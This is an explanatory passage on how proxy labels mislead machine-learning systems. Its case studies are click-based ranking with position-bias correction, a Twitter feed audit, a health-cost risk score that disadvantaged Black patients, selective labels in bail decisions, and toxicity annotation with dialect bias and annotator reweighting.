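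The weights have changed considerably. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from New York University's research centre CSMaP, reports that in 2023 a like was worth half a retweet, as it is now, but a reply was worth 27 retweets and a reply that the post's author answered was worth 75. Platforms adjust these numbers often. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us* noted that Twitter had already updated the file once since publishing it. Kumari's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* reports that X withheld the parts of the system that use its Grok model to predict whether a post breaks the rules.

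### When a choice doesn't reveal a preference

All these systems assume that a choice reveals a preference: people click on what they want, and watch longer what they want more. Developers assume the same when they treat a thumbs-up as approval of a chat assistant's answer, or Reddit votes as a sign that a web page is worth reading. (Arrests and hires also serve as labels, although there the choice belongs to a police officer or an employer.)

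The assumption that clicks and watch time show what people value fails in at least three ways. People choose only from what the service shows them, so a click on the best of ten poor results looks the same in the log as a click on a good one. They also click on whatever comes first, partly because many never look further down. And they act on impulses they wouldn't endorse if asked, as when a furious argument holds their attention for ten minutes.

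Engineers can do quite a lot about the second problem, because they know where they put each item.

### The correction for position

Joachims and colleagues start from a simple model of a user reading a list of results. The chance that she sees a result depends only on its rank, and she clicks a result exactly when she sees it and finds it relevant. The probability of a click is then a product:

$$P(\text{click}) = P(\text{seen at that rank}) \times P(\text{relevant})$$

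Dividing a result's click rate by the chance that users see it gives an estimate of its relevance. If everybody sees rank 1 but only 20 per cent of users look as far as rank 3, the estimate for a result at rank 3 is five times its click rate.

| Result | Rank | Chance of being seen | Clicks in 100 showings | Raw rate | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1.0 | 30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| C | 3 | 0.2 | 12 | 0.12 | 0.60 |

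Only about 20 of the 100 people saw C, and 12 of them clicked it, a rate of about 60%. Correcting for how many people saw each item puts C ahead of A, which has the higher raw click rate.

In practice many queries occur only once, so there is no click rate to correct. Joachims and colleagues therefore weight each click by 1/p, where p is the chance that the user saw a result at that rank. A relevant result produces a click with probability p, and the click then counts 1/p, so on average the result counts p × 1/p = 1 wherever it stood in the list. They train the new ranker to put clicked results near the top, with these weights. For n logged queries, it minimises

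$$\hat{R} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{queries}}\;\sum_{\text{clicked results}} \frac{\text{rank in the new list}}{p_{\text{old rank}}}$$

If p is right and never zero, the expected value of this average equals the average the engineers would get if they knew every relevant result.

To estimate p, the engineers swap results for a small share of searches. If A gets 30 clicks per hundred showings at rank 1 but only 6 at rank 3, people see rank 3 about a fifth as often as rank 1. Only these ratios matter, because multiplying every p by the same number doesn't change which ranker scores best.

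The correction assumes that the chance of seeing a result at a given rank is the same for every query and every user, and that an eye-catching title doesn't change it. It also assumes that rank doesn't influence people once they have seen a result. Some users click the top result because they trust the search engine, which would make A look more relevant than it is. Joachims and colleagues say their model can be extended to cover this trust bias, but they leave the extension out of the paper. Mistaken clicks do less harm, because the best ranker still gets the best score, given enough data, as long as people click irrelevant results at the same rate at every rank and less often than relevant ones.

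Dividing by 0.2 also multiplies the random error in C's rate by five, so the corrected rate is 0.60, give or take about 0.16. With 100 showings each, C's lead over A is less than two standard errors, which is suggestive but not conclusive.

The correction cannot fix some problems. A result that nobody could have seen has p = 0, and no weight can recover clicks that never happened. Dividing by p also does not change what a click means. If users click a misleading headline whenever they see it, the corrected data will still show that they find it relevant.

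### When the output becomes the next training set

The ranking determines which results people see, people can click only what they see, and their clicks train the next ranking. Suppose the search engine in the example sorts results by raw click rate and retrains every week. A stays first and C stays third, so next week's log looks the same. To overtake A, C would need more than 30 clicks in 100 showings, but only 20 users look that far down, so C would lose even if all of them clicked it. If C had started first, it would have received 60 clicks, and A, in third place, would have received 6. Whichever result starts first stays first, and each week's data appear to support that order.

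Joachims and colleagues simulated one turn of this loop. They used a Yahoo collection of search queries for which human judges had rated the documents, so they knew which results were relevant. They trained a weak ranker on 1 per cent of the ratings and used it to order the results for simulated users. These users looked at rank r with probability 1/r, and about a third of their clicks were on irrelevant results. Joachims and colleagues then trained two new rankers on those clicks, one with the correction and one without it.

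The ranker trained on uncorrected clicks barely improved with more data. The corrected ranker kept improving and approached the performance of one trained on all the human ratings. With few clicks, the corrected ranker did worse than the uncorrected one because random error affected it more. The simulated users behaved exactly as the correction assumes, so the test favoured the method. In tests with deliberately wrong probabilities, the correction still helped when the small probabilities were overestimated, but underestimating them could do harm.

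The method also worked on a live search engine for scientific articles, where the researchers collected 21 days of clicks. To compare two rankers, they mixed both sets of results in one list and recorded which ranker's results got more clicks for each query. The corrected ranker beat the engine's hand-tuned one on 87 queries, lost on 48 and tied on 83. It beat the ranker trained on raw clicks on 95 queries, lost on 60 and tied on 102. Clicks decided the winner in this test too, so it did not measure whether users were satisfied with what they found.

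To learn about items that nobody sees, a service has to show some of them anyway. X's code does this in a small way. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, it can lift one post with fewer than 1,000 impressions, by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers, to around the 15th or 16th place in a feed. Some users get a worse feed as a result.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

Correcting for position can't show whether people endorse their own clicks, so researchers have to ask them. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues asked 806 Twitter users in the United States in February 2023.

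Participants installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking algorithm had chosen for them and hid the page so they couldn't read it yet. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each participant followed. They mixed the two sets in random order and asked participants about every tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter. The researchers had registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance. The table gives the difference between the algorithm's tweets and the most recent ones in standard deviations. Social scientists often call a difference of 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

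| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, political tweets | −0.18 |

Overall, users said they liked the algorithm's choices very slightly more than a plain list of recent tweets, but for political tweets they preferred the plain list. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the algorithm than without it. A designer who measured success by time spent would conclude that the algorithm served users much better than their answers suggest.

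The recent tweets all came from accounts people had chosen to follow, so the comparison partly separates the algorithm's influence from that choice. Milli and colleagues point out that people tend to follow accounts the algorithm has shown them, and that people who tweet may learn to write what it promotes. The algorithm had therefore probably already influenced the comparison list, which would make its measured effect smaller than its true effect.

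The audit also can't show lasting harm, because participants reported how they felt after each tweet, and those feelings may fade. An experiment on Facebook and Instagram, which Milli and colleagues cite, changed people's feeds for up to three months and found no significant effect on hostility between political camps.

### Problems with asking people

The same researchers tried ranking by stated preference. They took the roughly twenty tweets each participant had judged, scored "yes" as 1, "indifferent" as 0 and "no" as −1, and kept the ten with the highest scores. The new lists were less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, mainly because they contained fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. People asked to reflect may thus choose a feed that agrees with them, and a designer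 worried about polarisation might not want to certify that choice either.

The small pool may explain part of this result. The algorithm had picked about half of those tweets, and participants might have welcomed civil tweets from their opponents if there had been more of them. When Milli and colleagues broke ties between equally rated tweets by ranking the non-hostile ones higher, hostile content fell sharply and users saw no more tweets from their own side. That choice came from the researchers' own view of what a good feed contains, not from the users' ratings.

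Survey answers can be careless as well. Participants answered a list of questions about each of some twenty tweets in a row, and although the researchers excluded people who failed attention checks, they can't rule out fatigue. The people willing to install the extension were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a 2020 national survey. Among participants, 53 per cent were under 35 and 56 per cent were Democrats, compared with 33 per cent and 43 per cent in the survey.

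Nearly every visit to a platform produces clicks, but few users fill in surveys or press "not interested", so engagement remains the main signal for ranking. Engineers can train a model to predict how users who don't answer surveys would have responded, but this assumes that they resemble the users who do. The evidence engineers have about these users is mostly what they clicked on and watched.

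## Health costs as a label for health needs

Hospitals want to know which patients most need care, but nobody records need. Insurers do record what they paid for each patient, and developers of medical software have long trained their models on that figure instead. A recorded quantity that stands in for an unrecorded one is called a proxy label. Websites use one when they treat clicks as a measure of what their users value. The best-documented failure of a proxy label involves a risk score that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care.

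### The score and its cut-offs

Many US health systems run care-management programmes that give people with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses, extra primary care appointments and help coordinating their treatment. Places are expensive, so health systems rely on commercial software to find the patients who would benefit most. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one of the largest of these products. It covers about 70 million patients a year, according to slides from SCAN Health Plan's *Dissecting algorithmic bias*.

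The researchers followed primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. Of these, 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as white, and all were insured. Outsiders can rarely examine commercial software closely, but this team had the software's inputs, label and predictions, along with records of what later happened to the patients.

The inputs were age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medications and detailed costs, all taken from the previous year's insurance claims. The developers excluded race. The label was the patient's total medical spending in the following year. Patients above the 97th percentile of predicted spending qualified for the programme automatically. For those above the 55th percentile, the hospital sent details to the patient's doctor and asked whether the patient would benefit from joining.

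### Patients with equal scores

This arrangement assumes that two patients with the same score have about the same need for care. Obermeyer and colleagues tested that assumption by counting each patient's active chronic conditions. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had 4.8 conditions on average and white patients had 3.8.

Counting illnesses does not show how severe they are, so the team also compared laboratory results and vital signs. Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol, than white patients with the same score. Their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher. Earlier clinical studies link a gap of that size to a 7.6 per cent difference in mortality, and the gap in blood sugar control to a 30 per cent difference.

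The researchers ran a simulation to see how this affected places in the programme. They replaced healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. At the 97th percentile, the Black share of those who qualified automatically rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The size of the increase depends on measuring need by the number of conditions, but the share rose at every cut-off above the 50th percentile.

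### Why lower spending did not mean better health

Among patients with the same number of conditions, the hospital's Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than its white patients. Among patients with the same specific illnesses, the difference was $1,144. Average spending did not show this gap. Black patients cost more on average, at $8,442 a year against $7,540, but they were also considerably sicker, with an average of 1.90 active conditions against 1.20.

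Black patients also had fewer outpatient visits and less spending on specialists and inpatient surgery, but more spending on emergency care and dialysis.

Obermeyer and colleagues suggest two broad explanations. Distance, transport, work or child care can make it hard for even insured people to get to a doctor, and these obstacles affect poor patients most. Race may also affect care directly. In one trial, researchers randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a white doctor, and those with a Black doctor accepted more of the recommended preventive care. Other studies have found lower trust in the health system among Black patients, and mistaken beliefs among doctors about Black patients' tolerance of pain. The hospital's data cannot show how much each factor contributes.

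Leaving race out of the inputs did not help, because the claims already reflected the difference. A patient who had seen few specialists one year had lower costs and fewer recorded procedures, so the software predicted, usually correctly, that the patient's costs would be low the next year.

### An accurate prediction of the wrong quantity

The software passed the standard test of fairness for a prediction of this kind. Let R be the risk score and C the cost in the following year. A score is calibrated across two groups if people with the same score go on to have the same average outcome, whichever group they belong to:

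$$E[C \mid R, \text{Black}] = E[C \mid R, \text{white}]$$

Black and white patients with the same risk score went on to have similar health costs, though Black patients' costs were, if anything, slightly higher. At the median score, costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. In the top 5 per cent of scores, they were $35,541 and $34,059. When Obermeyer and colleagues compared health instead of cost, they found a large gap between Black and white patients with the same score.

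An invented example shows how a model can predict costs accurately and still be racially biased on health. Suppose each chronic condition leads to $2,000 of spending for a white patient and $1,500 for a Black patient, and a model predicts spending without error. It then predicts $6,000 for a white patient with three conditions and for a Black patient with four. If the programme admits everyone predicted to cost more than $6,000, it takes a white patient with four conditions but turns away a Black patient with the same number. As Obermeyer and colleagues put it, "accurate prediction of costs necessarily means being racially biased on health".

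Testing on new patients would not have revealed the fault. If a developer holds back a third of the records for testing, those records also have cost labels, and the loss is computed from predicted and actual costs without any measure of health. A better model or a million more patients would bring the predictions closer to actual spending, but the two groups would still differ in health at the same score.

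The fairness measures in the COMPAS dispute have the same limitation. Northpointe relied on calibration and ProPublica on equalised odds, which requires that, among people with the same actual outcome, every group receives each prediction at the same rate. Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018) note in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* that a model can satisfy either measure and still preserve a bias in the record.

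### Checking that a measure fits its name

Social scientists have long asked whether a recorded number measures what it is supposed to measure. They call what they want to measure, such as intelligence, poverty or need for care, a construct. A measure has construct validity to the extent that it captures the construct. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, brought this idea into research on algorithmic fairness. They distinguish validity from reliability, the degree to which repeated measurements give similar results. Insurance records are very reliable, since two clerks who add up the same bills will reach the same total.

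Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven parts. Two are fairly informal and concern whether the measure looks plausible at first sight and what consequences its use has. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on language models as judges, summarises the other five. The table applies them to the hospital's figures.

| Type of validity | Question | Cost as a measure of need |
|---|---|---|
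| Content | Does the measure cover all relevant aspects of the construct? | No. A bill leaves out care that a patient needed and never received. |
| Convergent | Does it agree with other measures of the construct? | On average, yes. Sicker patients cost more. |
| Discriminant | Does it also pick up something else? | Yes. It varies with race among equally sick patients. |
| Predictive | Does it predict related outcomes? | Yes. A high predicted cost is a good sign of future emergency and hospital care. |
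| Hypothesis | Does it support what people already know about the construct? | Not well. It ranks people with worse diabetes no higher than healthier people. |

Cost does well on the checks a developer can run on all patients together. For the discriminant check, someone must first suspect that a particular difference between patients matters, such as race, income or distance from a clinic, then find a second measure of need and compare the groups. No standard procedure lists every difference worth checking.

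The second measure, a count of chronic conditions, may also be flawed because it relies on diagnoses, and people who rarely see a doctor get fewer of those. If Black patients' conditions go undiagnosed more often, the true health gap between them and white patients is larger than the study reported.

### The same patients under three labels

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models on the hospital's data. They again left out race, and changed only the label between models. One model predicted total cost, and another predicted avoidable cost, meaning the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays. The third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up during the year. They trained the models on two thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. The table describes the 3 per cent of patients whom each model ranked highest.

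| Label used in training | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on the label it was trained on, but the differences were modest. On avoidable cost, for example, the models trained on total cost and on chronic conditions came within half a percentage point of each other. A buyer comparing the three models on predictive performance would have had no strong reason to reject any of them. Yet the share of Black patients in the top group was almost twice as high with the model trained on chronic conditions as with the one trained on total cost.

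The hospital's doctors corrected only a little of this. They made the final decision for most patients. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2 per cent were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3 per cent, which is not a statistically significant difference. If the doctors had picked the patients with the worst predicted health at each score, the figure would have been 26.9 per cent.

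The programme is meant to benefit patients through extra care, but none of the three labels measures that benefit. Some very sick patients may gain little from a nurse's attention, while someone less sick might avoid a hospital stay because of it. To measure benefit, researchers would have to compare similar patients with and without the programme. Health systems skip this difficult step and assume that the patients with the greatest need will benefit most.

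### What developers and regulators did next

Obermeyer and colleagues finished their analysis before contacting the manufacturer. The company then repeated the analysis on a national dataset of 3,695,943 commercially insured patients and confirmed the result. By one measure, Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then kept the same inputs and training process but replaced the cost label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. This reduced the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758.

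That figure comes from a first trial of the new label, and the paper reports only a plan to include such improvements in a future version. The researchers also offered free help to other organisations that wanted to remove bias from health care algorithms, according to *Research Insights* from NIHCM, the foundation that funded the study.

A 2024 rule from the US Department of Health and Human Services required hospitals and insurers that take federal money to make reasonable efforts to identify patient-care decision tools that use race, sex, age or disability as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. Such a search would have identified the care-management software because it used age and sex, but would not have drawn attention to its use of health costs as the label.

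### Arrests and past hires

Police and employers also keep records that developers use as labels. Arrest records, like the reoffending data behind COMPAS, depend partly on where officers look. Obermeyer and colleagues cite a 2016 paper by Kristian Lum and William Isaac on this problem in policing algorithms.

When police use a model trained on arrests to plan patrols, errors in its forecasts can sustain themselves. For example, two districts may have equal amounts of crime, but past patrols produced 60 arrests in one and 40 in the other. If the police divide their patrols 60 to 40, they will probably record about 60 and 40 arrests again, and the new data will seem to confirm the forecast. If they send every patrol to the district with the higher forecast, all new arrests will come from there. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Danielle Ensign and colleagues, 2018) analyses this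 kind of loop mathematically. A search engine that retrains on raw clicks creates a similar loop, but the one in policing harms residents of the more heavily patrolled district.

Employers often train software to find good candidates using their past hiring decisions or supervisors' ratings. A model trained on past hires learns to predict the employer's decisions. If recruiters used to pass over capable women, the model will rate similar women poorly, and it will still score well when the employer tests it against more of those recruiters' decisions. Ratings are closer to a measure of job performance, but supervisors' prejudices can affect them, and they exist only for people who got the job.

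### Bail and missing outcomes

Researchers call labels selective when the outcome is known only for people whom an earlier decision-maker selected. The standard example is bail, the release of defendants before trial. Courts can observe whether a released defendant reoffends, but not whether a jailed defendant would have done so if released.

Suppose 100 defendants have identical files. The judge releases 60 of them, and 12 of the 60 reoffend, which is 20 per cent. A model trained on the released defendants will predict 20 per cent for anyone with that file. But the data are consistent with a true rate for the whole group anywhere from 12 per cent, if none of the 40 detained defendants would have reoffended, to 52 per cent, if all of them would have.

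Judges also see things that the file leaves out. One defendant may have threatened a witness in the courtroom, and another may have brought a family and an employer to vouch for him. If judges use such information well, the people they detain are riskier than their files suggest, and a model trained on released defendants will underestimate their risk. If judges detain people out of prejudice, the model may overestimate their risk. Testing the model on more released defendants cannot show which error it makes, because the detained defendants are missing from the test too.

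Insurers record a cost for every patient, so the problem with cost labels is what they measure. In the bail case the label may be sound, but it exists only for defendants who were released. Researchers can recover some of the missing information when courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, as Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues did in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). Suppose a lenient judge releases 80 of every 100 defendants and a strict one releases 60. Because outcomes are known for all 80, researchers can have a model pick the 20 riskiest of them to detain, then compare the outcomes of the remaining 60 with those of the strict judge's 60. They still can't learn how the 20 defendants the lenient judge jailed would have behaved if released.

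### Is choosing a label a value judgement?

The philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson argues in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?* (2024) that machine learning could not be free of values even in principle, however careful the engineers or unprejudiced the data. Her argument starts from underdetermination, the problem behind Mitchell's remark about programs without bias. Many rules fit the same examples equally well, so something besides the data has to narrow the choice. *Machine Learning and the Ethics of Induction* (Ratti 2026) gives the example of telling French bulldogs from Boston terriers by their measurements, where rules that do equally well on known dogs can disagree about the next one.

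Johnson calls the assumptions that do this canons of inductive inference. The philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn's list of them includes accuracy, simplicity, consistency, breadth of scope and fruitfulness. Defenders of value-free science accept that researchers need such canons, but regard them as epistemic values, which serve the search for truth and have nothing to do with politics.

Johnson denies that anyone can draw this line cleanly. Researchers have to justify preferring one canon to another, and she thinks their reasons will eventually involve social aims. Consistency with accepted theories, for instance, suits people who are content with what those theories leave out. A canon can also contain a social assumption. Her example is a sleeping drug that regulators approved after trials ignored differences in how men and women metabolise it. Treating the male body as the standard made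 the research simpler, and women took doses that were too high.

She adds an older argument, which philosophers call inductive risk. Induction can always go wrong, so someone has to decide how much confidence is enough, and the answer depends on how harmful a mistake would be. A fairly high error rate is tolerable in a program that detects people in order to switch on an office light, but not in a self-driving car.

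Sterkenburg (2025), in *Values in Machine Learning*, finds the blanket conclusion that everything in machine learning is value-laden unsatisfying. He asks why engineers design a learning algorithm one way and not another, and finds that some of their reasons are epistemic. For example, the designers of an early network for reading handwritten digits believed that a feature detector that is useful in one part of an image will probably be useful elsewhere, so they built that assumption into the network. They also had a theoretical reason to keep the network simple, because a mathematical guarantee of accuracy on new cases is stronger when the set of possible models is smaller.

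Sterkenburg also objects to a shortcut in the argument. If no assumption about the future has an ultimate justification, as David Hume's problem of induction suggests, then social values cannot supply one either, or they would have solved Hume's problem. He does not conclude that algorithms are value-free. He accepts that non-epistemic judgements are unavoidable in practice, and that designers also make choices for convenience, such as a loss function that a computer can minimise easily. He sets aside how the problem is framed and how data are selected, where he agrees that values typically enter.

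The choice between cost and illness belongs to that earlier stage. Even with unlimited data and flawless models of both quantities, the hospital would still have to decide which model to use, although it would face no underdetermination in Johnson's sense. Values therefore enter this choice even if Sterkenburg's reply to her argument from underdetermination succeeds.

Her points about the canons fit the case better. The three retrained models performed so similarly that accuracy was no basis for choosing between them, and cost had other virtues. It is a single number, insurers record it for everybody, and it was the industry's usual choice. The Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used algorithms by how well they predicted it. Assuming that equal spending indicates equal illness in everyone is a simplification much like the one in the drug trial, and it disadvantaged the people who already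 received less care.

Sterkenburg's distinction is still useful, because part of the mistake was factual. Data can show whether cost tracks need equally well for Black and white patients, and even a designer with no interest in racial justice would have to get this right to predict need. A hospital that cared only about money would also have had reason to change the label. According to Obermeyer and colleagues, care-management programmes do not reduce spending overall. They mainly prevent emergencies and hospital stays, while spending on primary care and home help goes up. Avoidable cost is therefore a better target than total cost on financial grounds, and that change alone raised the Black share of the top group from 14.1 to 21.0 per cent. Raising it further, to 26.7 per cent, requires judging that illness matters beyond what it costs to treat.

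The argument that more harmful errors call for stronger evidence applies mainly to the decision to accept cost as a measure of need. An economist studying national spending could reasonably accept that measure because of a high correlation. A company whose software affects the care of millions of people should demand more evidence, including a comparison between groups, because a mistake would harm sick patients. The argument has little bearing on the cut-off, since the hospital has a limited number of places and moving the cut-off from the 97th to the 90th percentile would admit more people without changing their order.

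Obermeyer and colleagues call the manufacturer's choice reasonable and the bias inadvertent. Ruha Benjamin is harsher in her commentary on the study, *Assessing risk, automating racism*, arguing that such inequity persists because designers and buyers do not think carefully about systemic racism. Both can be right, since cost was a defensible first guess, but the check that exposed the bias needed only records that a hospital already had.

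## Toxic comments: whose judgement becomes the label

Developers who want software to detect abuse have to pay people to read comments and judge how offensive they are, because no existing record contains that information. Those people often disagree. The best-known labels of this kind come from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary. Since 2017 Jigsaw has also offered a free program called Perspective, trained on such labels, which scores text for "toxicity". At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day, according to *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026).

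### The question that annotators answered

For *Ex Machina* (2016), Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon drew on 63 million comments from the discussion pages of English Wikipedia. Only about 1 per cent of those comments are personal attacks, so a random sample would have contained very few attacks for a program to learn from. The researchers took 37,611 comments at random and added 78,126 that users had written around the time Wikipedia blocked them for personal attacks. About 17 per cent of the added comments were attacks.

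At least ten crowd workers read each comment and answered the question "Does the comment contain a personal attack or harassment?" The researchers had tested several wordings on 1,000 comments and kept the one that produced the most agreement. This is a sensible way to find a clear question, but it also selects against wordings that reveal real differences of opinion. Even so, agreement was only 0.45 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure related to Cohen's kappa that can be used when different people read different comments.

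Jigsaw's later, larger corpus contains about 1.8 million comments from Civil Comments, a commenting platform that closed in 2017. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) reports that annotators rated each comment "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" or "Not Toxic". Most comments had between three and ten annotators, according to VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI*, but some had thousands. The published score is the share of annotators who chose "Very Toxic" or "Toxic", so seven out of ten gives 0.7. Many later users reduced this score to a yes-or-no label. *Reading Between the Demographic Lines* (2020), for example, counts every comment with a score of at least 0.5 as toxic, which is roughly a majority vote.

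Jigsaw publicly defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave the discussion. Hartmann and colleagues point out that the instructions to annotators were looser, because either rudeness or the expected effect was enough for the label. A blunt remark among friends could therefore count as toxic even if nobody would leave over it. It is also doubtful that toxic comments make people leave. In one experiment they cite, people spent less time on the site when toxic posts were removed from their feeds, so such posts evidently keep some readers there.

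### Harmless sentences about gay people

An early version of Perspective gave the sentence "I am a gay man" a high toxicity score. Jigsaw's own researchers reported this failure and attributed it mainly to the selection of examples. People who attack gay men online use the word "gay", and the training data had too few harmless comments containing it. In the Civil Comments corpus, 28 per cent of the comments that mention gay or lesbian people are toxic, compared with 8 per cent of all comments. Even if annotators had labelled every comment correctly, a program could learn to treat the word as a sign of toxicity.

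Borkan and colleagues measured the problem with simple made-up sentences. They calculated how often Perspective gave a higher score to a toxic sentence without a particular word than to a harmless sentence with it. A perfect program would always do so, and random guessing would do so half the time. The first version of Perspective did so 43 per cent of the time for "homosexual" and 57 per cent for "gay". Jigsaw then added harmless examples containing such words, and by the sixth version the figures had risen to 91 and 84 per cent. On real comments, the improvement was mostly in short ones, where Jigsaw had added the most examples.

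Extra examples don't help when annotators misread the comments in the first place.

### Misread tweets

African American English is a variety of English with its own grammar and vocabulary, and some words that outsiders hear as hostile are friendly or neutral among its speakers. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) found that annotators in several widely used datasets had rated tweets with features of this dialect as more toxic. Models trained on those ratings were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English or by someone who identified as African American. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) found racial bias in classifiers trained on each of five Twitter datasets.

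Sap and colleagues also ran an experiment, since a higher rate of flags doesn't by itself prove that the flags are wrong. They told some annotators which dialect a tweet was likely to be in, or asked them to think about the author's likely race. Annotators who knew the dialect were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive. Since the researchers changed only what they told the annotators, some of the original labels must have come from missing information, which is relatively easy to supply.

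Information can't fix everything, because annotators also bring their beliefs to the task. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) describes two online studies with participants of varied backgrounds and politics. Conservative participants, and those who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs, were less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic and more likely to rate African American English as toxic. These are associations, so they don't show what would happen if somebody's beliefs changed. But a company that recruits annotators mostly from one political camp will probably get different labels from one that recruits mostly from the other.

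Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022), in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, tested whether annotators' identity affects their ratings. They formed one pool of African American annotators, one of LGBTQ annotators and one of people who were neither, all in the United States. Each pool rated the same 25,500 comments from Civil Comments. *Modeling subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in toxic comment identification* (2023) reports that five annotators from each pool rated each comment. Annotators' identity had a statistically significant effect on the ratings that concerned identity. With some 380,000 ratings, however, even a small effect would be significant, so this alone doesn't show that identity matters much for the average comment.

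Raters' identities also don't reliably predict how strict they will be. Goyal and colleagues cite an earlier finding that women gave Wikipedia comments lower toxicity ratings than men did. Using expert raters doesn't guarantee that a classifier will treat groups equally, either. In another study they cite, a classifier trained on experts' labels flagged tweets associated with Black users as sexist at nearly twice the rate of those associated with white users.

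Perspective has the dialect problem too. Jigsaw never documented who its annotators were, so Hartmann and colleagues could not tell whether the annotators, their instructions or the texts they saw caused the problem.

### How a reliability score can punish knowledge

Dataset builders often try to improve on majority vote by giving more weight to reliable annotators. The classic method comes from the statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene, who published it in 1979 for combining doctors' conflicting records of the same patients. It is useful because nobody has to know the right answers in advance. In a simplified form it works like this:

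1. Take the majority vote on each comment as a first estimate of its label.
2. For each annotator, calculate the share of comments on which they agree with the estimated labels. Call this share r, the annotator's reliability.
3. Estimate the labels again, with each vote weighted by the annotator's reliability.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the estimates stop changing.

If offensive and harmless are equally likely before anybody votes, the odds that a comment is offensive are

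$$\text{odds} = \frac{\prod_{\text{flagged it}} \dfrac{r}{1-r}}{\prod_{\text{passed it}} \dfrac{r}{1-r}}$$

An annotator with r = 0.96 multiplies or divides the odds by 24, and one with r = 0.5 has no effect. (The full method gives each annotator two error rates, one for offensive comments and one for harmless ones, and also estimates how common offensive comments are.)

Now suppose that five annotators read 100 comments. Annotators D and E know a dialect that A, B and C misread as insulting.

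| Kind of comment | Number | A, B and C answer | D and E answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | 20 | Offensive | Offensive |
| Harmless, no dialect | 60 | Harmless | Harmless |
| Harmless, in the dialect | 20 | Offensive | Harmless |

Each annotator also mislabels four of the first 80 comments, and no two annotators mislabel the same one. The majority is right about all 80 and wrong about the 20 in dialect. In the second step, A, B and C agree with the estimated labels on 96 comments and D and E on 76, so their estimated reliabilities are 0.96 and 0.76. The true reliabilities are 0.76 for A, B and C and 0.96 for D and E.

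In the third step, each flag from A, B or C multiplies the odds that a comment is offensive by 24, while each dissent from D or E divides them by only about 3.2. A three-to-two vote to flag a dialect comment therefore becomes odds of roughly 1,400 to 1 that it is offensive. Repeating the steps changes no labels, and the procedure ends by giving the wrong label a very high probability.

It can even do worse than majority vote. Suppose A understands the next dialect comment and, like D and E, marks it as inoffensive, while B and C flag it. The majority is right, but these reliabilities give odds of 2.4 to 1 that the comment is offensive. A manager who looked at the reliability scores might well dismiss D and E.

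The method assumes that annotators make mistakes independently of one another, given the true label. A, B and C break that assumption because they share a misreading. The method works well when the assumption roughly holds and most annotators do better than chance. If D and E were clicking at random, they would match the estimated labels about half the time, and the method would stop counting their votes, whereas a majority vote would still count them. The full version can also correct for an annotator who is consistently too strict.

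A few trusted labels can correct the result in this example, but the developers would first have to suspect that dialect was the problem. If they ask speakers of the dialect for the correct labels on the 20 comments and hold those labels fixed, the estimated accuracy is 0.96 for D and E and 0.76 for the others. The odds are then 18 to 1 that the next dialect comment with the same three-to-two split is harmless.

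*The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on data annotation, objects to treating annotators as "noisy sensors" whose errors can be removed statistically. The objection seems too sweeping for questions with a factual answer. It fits toxicity better, because there may be no single true label against which to measure an annotator's reliability.

### Keeping the ratings apart

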